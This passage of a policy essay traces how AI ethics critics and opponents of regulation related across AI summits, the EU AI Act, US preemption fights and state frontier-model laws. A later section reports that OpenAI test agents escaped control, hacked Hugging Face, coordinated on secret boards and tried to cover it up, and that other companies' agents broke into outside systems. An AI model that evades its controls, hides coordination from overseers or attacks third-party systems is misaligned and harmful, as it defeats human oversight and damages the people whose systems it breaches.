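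Vance did not use the distraction argument or the hype argument. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" because he wanted reliable power plants and chip factories, and did not suggest that governments should deal with discrimination first. He compared AI to the steam engine rather than calling it overhyped. When he raised bias, he meant that AI should be free of ideology, and his examples were image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man. On jobs, he said that AI "will never replace human beings" and promised American workers "a seat at the table". The unions had used the same phrase in 2023, but it is a common idiom. Vance offered workers training and higher productivity, while the unions were worried about people losing their jobs because of decisions made by software.

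Vance said his view "doesn't mean" that "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). But American opponents of regulation welcomed the change of theme. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" after the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had focused on safety.

The R Street Institute, a deregulatory think tank, came closest to taking up the ethics critics' argument. Its post *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quoted Wired magazine's description of the first summit, at Bletchley, as a "doom-obsessed mess". But the quoted criticism came from a magazine, and R Street wrote the post after Vance had spoken, so it is not evidence of what influenced him. The same post attacked Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which warned about unsafe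 and biased algorithms, as "fundamentally fear-based". R Street evidently regarded worry about present harms as another form of the pessimism it wanted to end.

### Who refused to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris statement. Vance's speech cannot have shaped the version that the EU was preparing to adopt. That version is attached to a Council of the European Union note to delegations, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, four days before he spoke.

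A spokesman for the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain did not sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security. He said Britain agreed with much of it and denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. Taken at face value, this is a complaint that the statement said too little about danger. National security includes the weapons and cyberattacks that had worried governments at Bletchley, though it is a different subject from human extinction.

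The American government does not appear to have published a reason for refusing to sign the Paris statement. Vance's speech suggests several, including his dislike of excessive regulation and of European technology law. The administration had rejected safety as a theme, but it also refused to sign a statement on human rights, consumer protection and sustainability, so it was probably objecting to more than speculation about the end of the world.

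The people who worried most about advanced AI were unhappy too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", the same words the critics had used about Bletchley, and wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks and economic effects. Sam Altman, who had proposed AI licensing to the US Senate in 2023, said in Paris that Europe needed no further restrictions.

### Delhi and the disappearance of both subjects

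India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South. The headline of Nolan (2026), *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, paired the declaration with a "$200 billion boost". This time the United States and Britain endorsed the final text, as did China. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers.

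The declaration is mostly about spreading AI. Its signatories wanted affordable computing resources, wider use of AI in the economy and in science, and more training for workers. In the part on security, they recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not mention catastrophic risk, human rights, bias or privacy.

This was more than a favour to technology companies. Many of the endorsing countries are poor, and a government whose universities can't afford computing power may regard exclusion from AI as a present harm. But the declaration does nothing for someone wrongly refused a loan by a scoring program.

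The final texts compare as follows:

| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Growth and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Four of ten paragraphs, on severe risks, developers' duties, a policy agenda and research | One paragraph, which includes bias, privacy and human rights | Opening paragraphs on opportunity, and help for developing countries |
| Seoul, 2024 | Weapons and escape from human oversight, with a plan for thresholds | Privacy, copyright, workers' rights and energy use | Separate parts on innovation and inclusivity |
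| Paris, 2025 | "Safe" and "secure" in a list of seven adjectives | Human rights, gender equality, consumer rights and sustainability | Access to AI and smaller digital divides |
| Delhi, 2026 | No mention | Retraining and energy efficiency | Most of the text |

If talk of catastrophe had been keeping present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention once such talk receded. They did get more attention in the Paris summit's statement, which was accompanied by two or three initiatives, but most of that language was gone a year later in Delhi. Critics had attacked the Bletchley summit for neglecting bias and privacy, yet its declaration named both as urgent, while the Delhi declaration mentioned neither. The critics may still be right that catastrophic risk was a distraction at Bletchley, where officials spent most of their limited time on frontier models. But present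 harms did not get lasting attention when that focus receded, because the hosts of later summits gave the time to investment and access.

Four summits with four different hosts are not enough evidence to isolate a cause. A text that 87 countries will endorse is also likely to be vaguer than one agreed by 28, whatever its subject. But the other explanations for the change are better documented than the critics' influence. France and India wanted investment, and Trump had replaced Biden as American president. Biden's vice-president had wanted more done about present harms, while Trump's wanted less regulation. The 2023 letter called on Sunak to add subjects and people to the agenda and criticised the power of large technology companies, so a host could have used it to justify the Delhi declaration only by ignoring most of it.

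The quarrel might have done more damage than the letter. Unions and human rights groups could have campaigned with existential-risk advocates for a Paris statement that kept both the Seoul thresholds and the language on rights. They would have had a reasonable case, since ministers had already agreed to work on the thresholds. But they would still have needed to persuade Macron, who was looking for investors, and they would have been very unlikely to persuade Vance.

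## How the two groups acted when rules were decided

In the autumn of 2023, the European Union was finishing a law that companies would have to follow, while diplomats at Bletchley Park were agreeing on a non-binding text. Ethics critics and opponents of regulation both tried to influence the EU law, and both later joined the American fight over whether states may regulate AI. Their requests to legislators are better evidence of whose side they were on than their similar statements about extinction.

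### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 based duties on how people use AI. Software that screens job applicants would count as high-risk and be subject to strict duties, while a program that writes poetry would be subject to few. A general-purpose model can do both and has no fixed use, so its developer would have escaped most of the duties. The company that adapted the model to screen applicants would have had to comply instead.

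OpenAI objected to changes that legislators proposed to the EU's AI Act. Perrigo (2023) published a white paper that the company had sent to European officials in September 2022, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, though it admitted that customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The European Parliament left the amendment out of the version of the Act it approved in June 2023, and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for."

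This was already the wrong-tool argument. OpenAI was making it before it released ChatGPT and six months before the pause letter, so it can't have picked the argument up from the public quarrel over extinction. Microsoft took the same position in March 2023, asking the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

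The ethics critics asked for the opposite. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued that developers must be responsible for their models from data collection onwards. If a model has learned prejudice from its training data or memorised people's medical records, any product built on it can have the same fault, and the customer building the product usually can't inspect the data to find it. They wrote that such risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". They also wanted to close a loophole in the member states' draft that would have let a developer escape its duties by telling customers in the instructions not to use the model for anything high-risk.

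Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor signed this brief in April 2023, eleven months before they published their essay arguing that safety is not a property of models. The two are compatible, because the brief is mainly about faults in a model's own output and the essay is mainly about people who misuse it. But a lobbyist who quotes the essay to argue that the law should not regulate models is ignoring the brief.

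More surprisingly, the other signatories included people from both groups. Timnit Gebru signed the brief alongside Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, within weeks of accusing the Future of Life Institute of fearmongering. Six researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, also signed, as did Olle Häggström. So did Meredith Whittaker, who would soon call existential risk a ghost story. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 signatories, including institutions. They could agree because the brief does not mention extinction, so nobody had to concede which harm mattered most. Requiring developers to document and test their models is useful both for reducing bias and for keeping control of AI.

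The Parliament's June draft gave the ethics critics part of what they wanted. It would have required developers of foundation models to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Google and Microsoft asked member states to remove the copyright duty, and Microsoft also wanted references to independent experts removed. Meta sent a 134-page document of suggested changes. Ethics critics had demanded disclosure of training data, so the companies were directly opposing them on this point. Industry also had far better access to senior Commission officials. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings with these officials on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one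 with academics.

In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models, and the negotiations stalled. Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation", meaning codes of conduct without sanctions at first. According to Agence Europe, developers would have published data sheets with a model's intended uses and the results of studies on bias. The three governments therefore did not dismiss bias, but they were willing to let companies police it themselves.

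Their case against binding rules came largely from industry. The German start-up Aleph Alpha had lobbied for rules on applications only, and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that the German government took up this position. The company met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. In France, the start-up founder Stanislas Polu dined with President Macron and later wrote that the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it took its account of Aleph Alpha's position from the company's own papers. This is good evidence that the German government took up the wrong-tool argument from a company.

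People on both sides of the dispute about extinction criticised the three governments' plan. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) argued that it would shift costs and liability from the largest developers to thousands of small firms and public agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, disputed the claim that no other product is regulated at the level of the model in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). The two groups wrote separately, but both wanted the act to cover foundation models.

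The final compromise, reached in December 2023, suited the existential-risk advocates better than the ethics critics. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators deleted most of the binding duties the Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, and kept some transparency rules. Only models above a computing-power threshold had to meet stricter obligations, and at the time GPT-4 was the only such model.

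An ethics critic could cite this result to support the reverse charge, that extinction talk helped industry. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the focus on existential risk had given companies access to politicians and distracted from present harms, but it did not identify a negotiator who gave up the rights checks for that reason. Microsoft's behaviour is stronger evidence. In a paper dated 13 October, it argued that the act should cover only the most capable models, which would have exempted all less capable ones. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a tier for the most capable models. Google, however, asked negotiators to reject that tier, so the industry had no common plan to use frontier regulation to avoid broader rules.

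In the lobbying papers that Perrigo and Corporate Europe Observatory describe, the companies argued about applications, burdens and feasibility. They did not complain that legislators were neglecting present harms. That complaint would have been awkward for companies trying to remove rules on copyright and energy use.

### Both groups on one list of enemies

Opponents of regulation also attacked the ethics critics' field by name. In October 2023, during the European negotiations, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that a "mass demoralization campaign" had worked against technology for sixty years under various names. The list of names, as reproduced by 404 Media, begins with "existential risk" and also includes "trust and safety", "tech ethics", sustainability and risk management. According to 404 Media, Andreessen also argued that impeding AI in any way "is a form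 of murder". By that standard, a law that delays biased hiring software is as bad as a licensing requirement for frontier models.

Even some sympathetic readers thought this went too far. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described his case for the benefits of AI as powerful but criticized the list. A self-described techno-optimist columnist in Fortune (2023) objected that ethics and risk management could help guide progress.

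In July 2025 President Trump targeted the ethics critics' main subject in an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" an "existential threat to reliable AI", and counted as part of it the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, on which much research into discriminatory software relies. He ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor violated these principles, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

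The order applies only to government purchases, and Trump wrote that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". Yet his administration, which opposed most AI regulation, was willing to set conditions on what models produce once it had redefined bias as a fault of the left. Ethics critics who hoped that officials would pay more attention to discrimination if there were less talk of extinction had no reason to expect that from this White House.

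These attacks don't rule out borrowing, since people can use an argument while insulting whoever first made it. But neither Andreessen nor Trump would have persuaded his audience by saying that an AI ethics scholar agreed with him.

### The ban on state AI laws

The two groups' shared interests were most at risk when Congress considered preempting state AI laws. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The ban would have blocked state rules on both discrimination and catastrophic risk.

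Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ban, and so did 260 state legislators from all fifty states. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised another letter from more than a hundred organisations, including unions and civil rights groups. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argued against the ban at a House hearing in May. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had organised a coalition against SB 1047, defended the ban at the same hearing. Safety groups such as Encode (formerly Encode Justice) also campaigned against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it too, calling a ten-year moratorium too blunt.

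On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who would have accepted a ban had little reason to defend one that was already lost. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in defeating it, according to the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). She was concerned about protecting children, and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Worry about present harms therefore helped preserve the states' power to pass laws on frontier AI as well.

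Republican leaders tried again that autumn with an amendment to the annual defence bill, but the amendment failed. Michael Kleinman, who heads American policy at the Future of Life Institute, objected in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* that they were trying again even as House members heard about the "horrific impact" of chatbots on children. Ethics critics had accused the institute of ignoring people whom AI was already hurting, but Kleinman relied on such people to defend state law.

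Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Only Congress or a court could have removed them.

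The main argument for preemption was that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. The trade group CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist, using his own assumptions, expected from faster adoption of AI. This argument did not depend on ethics critics, who would have disputed it because the state laws included the protections they wanted.

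### The frontier laws that passed

Some states passed laws on the most capable models while Congress tried and failed to stop them. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a new California bill by Scott Wiener. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

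Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the new bill together with the Secure AI Project, a safety group. The coalition again combined people worried about catastrophe with people who had broader economic aims, and this time a leading AI company, Anthropic, endorsed the bill.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that dropped the ban on release and brought the text close to SB 53 before signing it in December, days after Trump's order against state laws. Under the final act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Even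 so, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

Illinois passed a third frontier safety law, SB 315, which Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) groups with those of California and New York. These laws mostly require developers to disclose, report or undergo audits. The duties are binding, so they count as frontier limits, but officials in California and New York cannot use them to refuse permission to train or release a model. A developer that publishes an honest account of a serious danger may have met much of its legal duty.

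If the hype and distraction arguments had made legislators unwilling to regulate frontier AI, these laws should have been difficult to pass. The critics may instead have influenced their content. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections, which are the main parts of SB 53. A more direct link is the June 2025 report by a group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. It recommended similar measures, which Wiener drew on for SB 53. Rishi Bommasani, Kapoor's co-author on the marginal-risk paper, was one of the report's lead writers, and Deborah Raji, whom Lofgren and Eshoo had cited against SB 1047, contributed to it.

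The same measures appealed to other people for other reasons. Dean Ball, who had welcomed the veto, proposed smaller bills on transparency and whistleblowers the next day. Large developers already published safety plans, so a duty to do so would change little for them. In New York, the strongest provision was dropped during negotiations with the governor, whom technology companies had been lobbying. The ethics critics therefore do not deserve sole credit or blame for the move from restrictions to disclosure. Where their contribution can be traced, they helped design a modest law that passed. Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, which counts against the claim that the critics deprived the public of a stronger law.

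### The federal bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws" that it considered too burdensome. Its framework also covered children's safety, electricity prices and intellectual property. Neil Chilson, a supporter of preemption at the Abundance Institute, told the Associated Press that it looked like "an attempt to build a larger tent". Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Here the opponents of state regulation offered protection from present harms in exchange for preemption. They did not use those harms to argue that extinction risk was a distraction.

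On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made a more serious offer, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, federal law would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or AI acting without meaningful human oversight.

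The draft could have divided the two groups. Existential-risk advocates would have gained national audits, which SB 53 lacks. Ethics critics would have kept most state law on discrimination and privacy, and could have decided that losing the frontier laws did not affect them. But Trahan's office acknowledged that the bill would override AB 2013, California's law on summaries of training data, and parts of SB 942, which requires marks on AI-generated content. The reply to the pause letter had asked for both kinds of rule. The division between rules on models and rules on their uses did not match the division between the two groups, because ethics critics also wanted to know how companies build their models.

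Neither side accepted the draft. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it disastrous and complained that it omitted algorithmic discrimination, fraud and deepfakes. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the cooperation between the parties but opposed preemption because it would deprive states of their own safeguards against them. Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026) reports both reactions and adds that 36 state attorneys general had signed a statement against any broad federal preemption. Unions also rejected the draft.

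Public Citizen's list of missing subjects resembles Zoe Lofgren's complaint about SB 1047 and has the same weakness, because states could have gone on regulating discrimination. Its objection to losing existing state protections is much stronger. The consumer group also cited a poll in which 56% of voters in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risks. It used public support for frontier regulation to defend the states and gave no sign that it considered such regulation a distraction.

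The two groups campaigned in parallel and have seldom signed the same document. Alex Hanna did sign the European brief with Hendrycks, but three years later she and Emily Bender criticised Bernie Sanders's panel on existential threat. She was evidently willing to join existential-risk advocates in asking for a specific duty on developers, but not in describing the danger as they do. A coalition that insists on a shared statement about extinction will therefore lose people who would have supported the law it wants.

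In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the narrower FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports. It would not affect state rules for businesses that use AI or state protections for minors. That version mainly threatened the existential-risk advocates' gains. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's act on discrimination. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to do this. So the executive branch was still trying to override the ethics critics' laws, even though the leading bill in Congress would leave them in place.

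By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The midterm elections had given Democrats majorities in both houses from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan had announced a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would make it a minimum standard, so states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text. California could then keep SB 53 if it was stricter than the federal act, but someone would have to decide how to compare a state law that requires faster incident reports with a federal law that requires audits.

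## The alarm of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had used secret message boards to plan the attack and try to cover it up (Futrelle, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on controlling future AI systems, put the risk of extinction over the next decade at more than 10% (Mint, *How would AI actually kill us all?*). Four days after Coxon's post, according to The Irish Times, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk and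 Sam Altman agreed. On 14 September Donald Trump dismissed the idea that AI would take over the world and said, "I am the Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026).

### The same claims with different conclusions

Ethics critics, left-wing writers and opponents of regulation all reacted within weeks, which makes their arguments easy to compare. Richard Seymour, a British socialist writer, argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that the alarm was a form of advertising. He did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said. But he thought warnings of extinction make the companies' work seem supremely important and worthy of unprecedented investment, and distract from the damage AI already does.

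The investor Steve Eisman, who profited from predicting the 2008 financial crisis, also thought the warnings were good for business. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that AI companies had no "moats" (protection from competitors) and were "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation". On 1 October Timnit Gebru made the same accusation, calling the companies' proposals "a ploy for regulatory capture" (Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Eisman was warning against regulation, but Gebru wanted the companies held liable under existing laws.

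Trump's argument was almost the reverse of the ethics critics', so he probably didn't take it from them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He assumed that strong rules would ruin the companies, and he blamed the alarm on "Destructive Forces" rather than on a scheme to shut out competitors.

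Trump also attacked one of the ethics critics' own causes. In another post that day, he blamed the same people for the warnings about AI and the complaints about data centres, and said they had earlier raised a false alarm about climate change (Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*). Gebru and Emily Bender had objected to the environmental impact of large models in 2021. By autumn 2026 this was a popular cause. The New Republic cites an August survey in which 75% of the public opposed data centre development in their communities. This gave Trump a political reason to treat the warnings and the complaints as one.

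Speaker Mike Johnson explained the word "hoax" more mildly, saying Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years" (Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). Five days earlier, Marcus had made nearly the same prediction, assuring his readers that AI would not kill everyone by 2030. But Marcus added that AI was already causing harm and posed many real risks, while Trump had written that AI takeover "and all other things bad" were a hoax, which, taken literally, includes discrimination and surveillance. Truthout complained that Trump had invoked science fiction and said nothing about the use of AI to wage war and invade people's privacy.

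Philip Ball made the distraction argument in Prospect, quoting Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London. If governments build regulations around a "future fantasy", Stilgoe wrote, "we lose sight of where the real power lies" and give up on governing the technology that exists. An opponent of regulation could quote "future fantasy", but would have to leave out the rest of the sentence. Ball also says informed people have been calling for oversight for years because of job losses, disinformation and the theft of intellectual property.

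Bender complained about whom journalists believe. Ball quotes her as lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In Ball's account, reporters listen in awe to people from the industry, whether those people promise wonders or predict doom, and either ignore critics or cast them as sceptics. Bender wanted many kinds of expertise to "counter the power being amassed by tech companies". Her request is reasonable, because a person who trains language models has no special knowledge of viruses or power grids.

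Ball's own version was less fair to Coxon, whom he called a "junior researcher". Opponents of regulation were belittling Coxon in a similar way. Marcus, who thought Coxon was wrong about the date of any catastrophe, objected that calling him an entry-level employee was absurd after he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus also reported that people "apparently on the right" were spreading lies about Coxon's career and portraying him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Democrats had timed their alarm to influence the midterm elections. Ball made no such accusation, but his description of Coxon could have helped those who did.

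Some of the technical arguments also matched. Seymour wrote that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. On Fox News, the presenter Jesse Watters said that AI has no reason to turn against people, because they switch it on and off and all it needs is electricity. Neither point settles whether AI is dangerous. Seymour concedes that researchers who describe a model as having goals can predict its behaviour well in a range of tests. If so, someone who worries about a hacking agent needs to show only that it will keep hacking, whether or not it wants anything.

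The hype argument explains the predictions better than it explains the incidents. Hugging Face raised the alarm about the July attack, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Outside researchers uncovered a later raid on RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry. Futrelle writes that the researchers accused OpenAI's agents of uploading some 2,000 malicious packages and trying to steal credentials, while OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". A company that wanted to advertise the power of its agents would hardly have played down what they had done. Companies did not invent the break-ins, though they could still profit from the fear afterwards.

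Andrew Ng, a technical sceptic, rejected the alarm. He called fears of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and blamed a "wave of PR" that he thought was meant, like earlier ones, to influence regulation and attract publicity. Ng worried that talk of extinction would distract engineers from testing and safeguards, whereas Stilgoe worried that it would distract governments from regulating.

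Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, also denied that extinction was a credible risk (NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*). She pointed out that Altman had once thought GPT-2, a model that now seems quaint, too dangerous to release. She added that a few large companies were trying to set the pace for everyone else. This is close to the capture argument, and her own smaller company might suffer if they succeeded. As with SB 1047, an official who wanted to cite a scientist who dismissed extinction risk did not need to cite Bender.

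### The agreement about existing law

Critics and opponents came close to recommending the same policy on legal liability. Gebru said that companies should face liability under existing law. Trump wrote on 19 September that the government would look for "BAD" and deal with it through the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Mark Zuckerberg said that competition and liability already gave AI laboratories enough reason to be careful. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one".

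The essayist Michael Lind used this agreement to argue against new rules. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), he wrote that Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both found existing laws "with modifications" adequate. Khan is an antitrust lawyer and not strictly an AI ethics critic, but she shares those critics' distrust of the largest companies. Like them, she had warned of distraction, writing that discussion of new legal regimes should not distract from the fact that AI is not exempt from existing laws.

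Lind quoted Khan by name and used her as a reason to resist comprehensive regulation, so this is documented uptake. He also misrepresented her. The passage he quotes ends, "We can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws." Khan wanted prosecutors to start work at once while legislators considered new rules. Lind kept only the enforcement, though any reader of his article could see that she wanted both. But he was writing for a magazine, and there is no sign that the White House relied on Khan.

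Lind also made the wrong-tool argument, saying that supporters of both comprehensive regulation and industry self-regulation wrongly treat AI as a single technology. He sees it as a tool with separate applications in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security. An ethics critic could agree with much of this. But sector rules do not easily cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory's test and attacks a code repository, because nobody has yet deployed it in any sector.

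A critical essay in The Contrarian makes the best case for using existing law. It borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until it disappears. The essay argues that by describing its agents as autonomous, OpenAI drew attention away from its own lax security and towards a mysterious creature. A court wouldn't need to decide whether AI could ever kill everyone before asking who ran the test, why the agents could reach the internet and who should pay Hugging Face.

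Liability is much weaker protection against a catastrophe. A lawsuit normally follows the injury, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. If a plausible accident could cause that much damage, a government has reason to require tests and safeguards beforehand. Ethics critics already accept this reasoning for other software, since they ask for audits of hiring programs even though rejected applicants can sue. Anyone who would rely on existing law only for frontier models therefore needs to explain why a hiring program should be audited but an agent that can break into a company's computers should not.

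### Who spread the backlash

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the fullest account of the campaign against people like Coxon. Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on Twitter (now X) and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that the research organisation METR is untrustworthy, and that existing liability law can replace regulation. All had circulated before, but each became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Johnston suggests that the attacks on METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident, were a response to Amodei's essay.

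Johnston found that much of the material came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included Andreessen Horowitz and three political groups, Leading The Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance For The Future. The *All-In* podcast and the White House also took part, and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Some busy accounts had no known industry ties, such as that of Mike Adams, the self-described "Health Ranger". Johnston mentions only "a few on the left", naming Jim Stewartson, who dismissed fears about safety as industry hype.

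If Johnston is right, opponents of regulation had their own writers, money and slogans and did not need help from ethics critics. But his method could have missed some of that help. He searched for posts promoting a particular story about the safety movement, so he was more likely to find people who tell that story than a linguist who thinks chatbots are overrated. He also looked mainly at Twitter, where Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had referred in February to the "remaining left corners of X". A search of Bluesky might have found many more critics, but only industry accounts that quoted or linked to Bender, Gebru or their colleagues would be evidence that the critics supplied opponents with arguments.

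Johnston also takes a side in the dispute. He says his opponents have "less-than-pure motivations" and welcomes the public's new concern about AI safety, though he admits that many well-funded groups are promoting the message of AI risk and deserve scepticism. His evidence that industry accounts were active is stronger than his suggestion of a coordinated campaign. A sudden rise in similar posts after a resignation viewed 173 million times could simply mean that many people with similar interests were reacting to the same news.

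The "woke left" label is the clearest sign in his data that the opponents were not borrowing from the ethics critics. American conservatives use "woke" as an insult for people concerned with racial and other injustice, which includes most scholars of algorithmic bias. Anyone who calls Coxon woke to discredit him assumes that the audience already despises those scholars. Andreessen had put the ethics critics and people who warn of existential risk on one list of enemies in 2023, and the posts of September 2026 grouped them in much the same way.

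The attacks on METR are a counterexample. The Contrarian described its staff as "true believers hired as the sober analysts of what happened", and mocked one of them for doubting that her marriage would last ten years before the singularity. The Contrarian wants companies held accountable, yet it attacked the same target as the accounts Johnston studied, on similar grounds. METR's beliefs are a fair reason to want a second investigation by people who don't share them. But without an outside report, the public would have had to rely more on OpenAI's own account, which The Contrarian had especially little reason to want.

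### The argument within the left

Writers on the left had been arguing about this before the alarm. The Transformer article accused the left of refusing to engage seriously with AI. It quoted Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had written that the left "completely abdicated their role" in discussing humanity's long-range future. It also quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, which all described chatbots as machines that predict or rearrange text without understanding it. It traced this "autocomplete view" to academic critics and said Bender was probably the person most responsible for the left adopting it.

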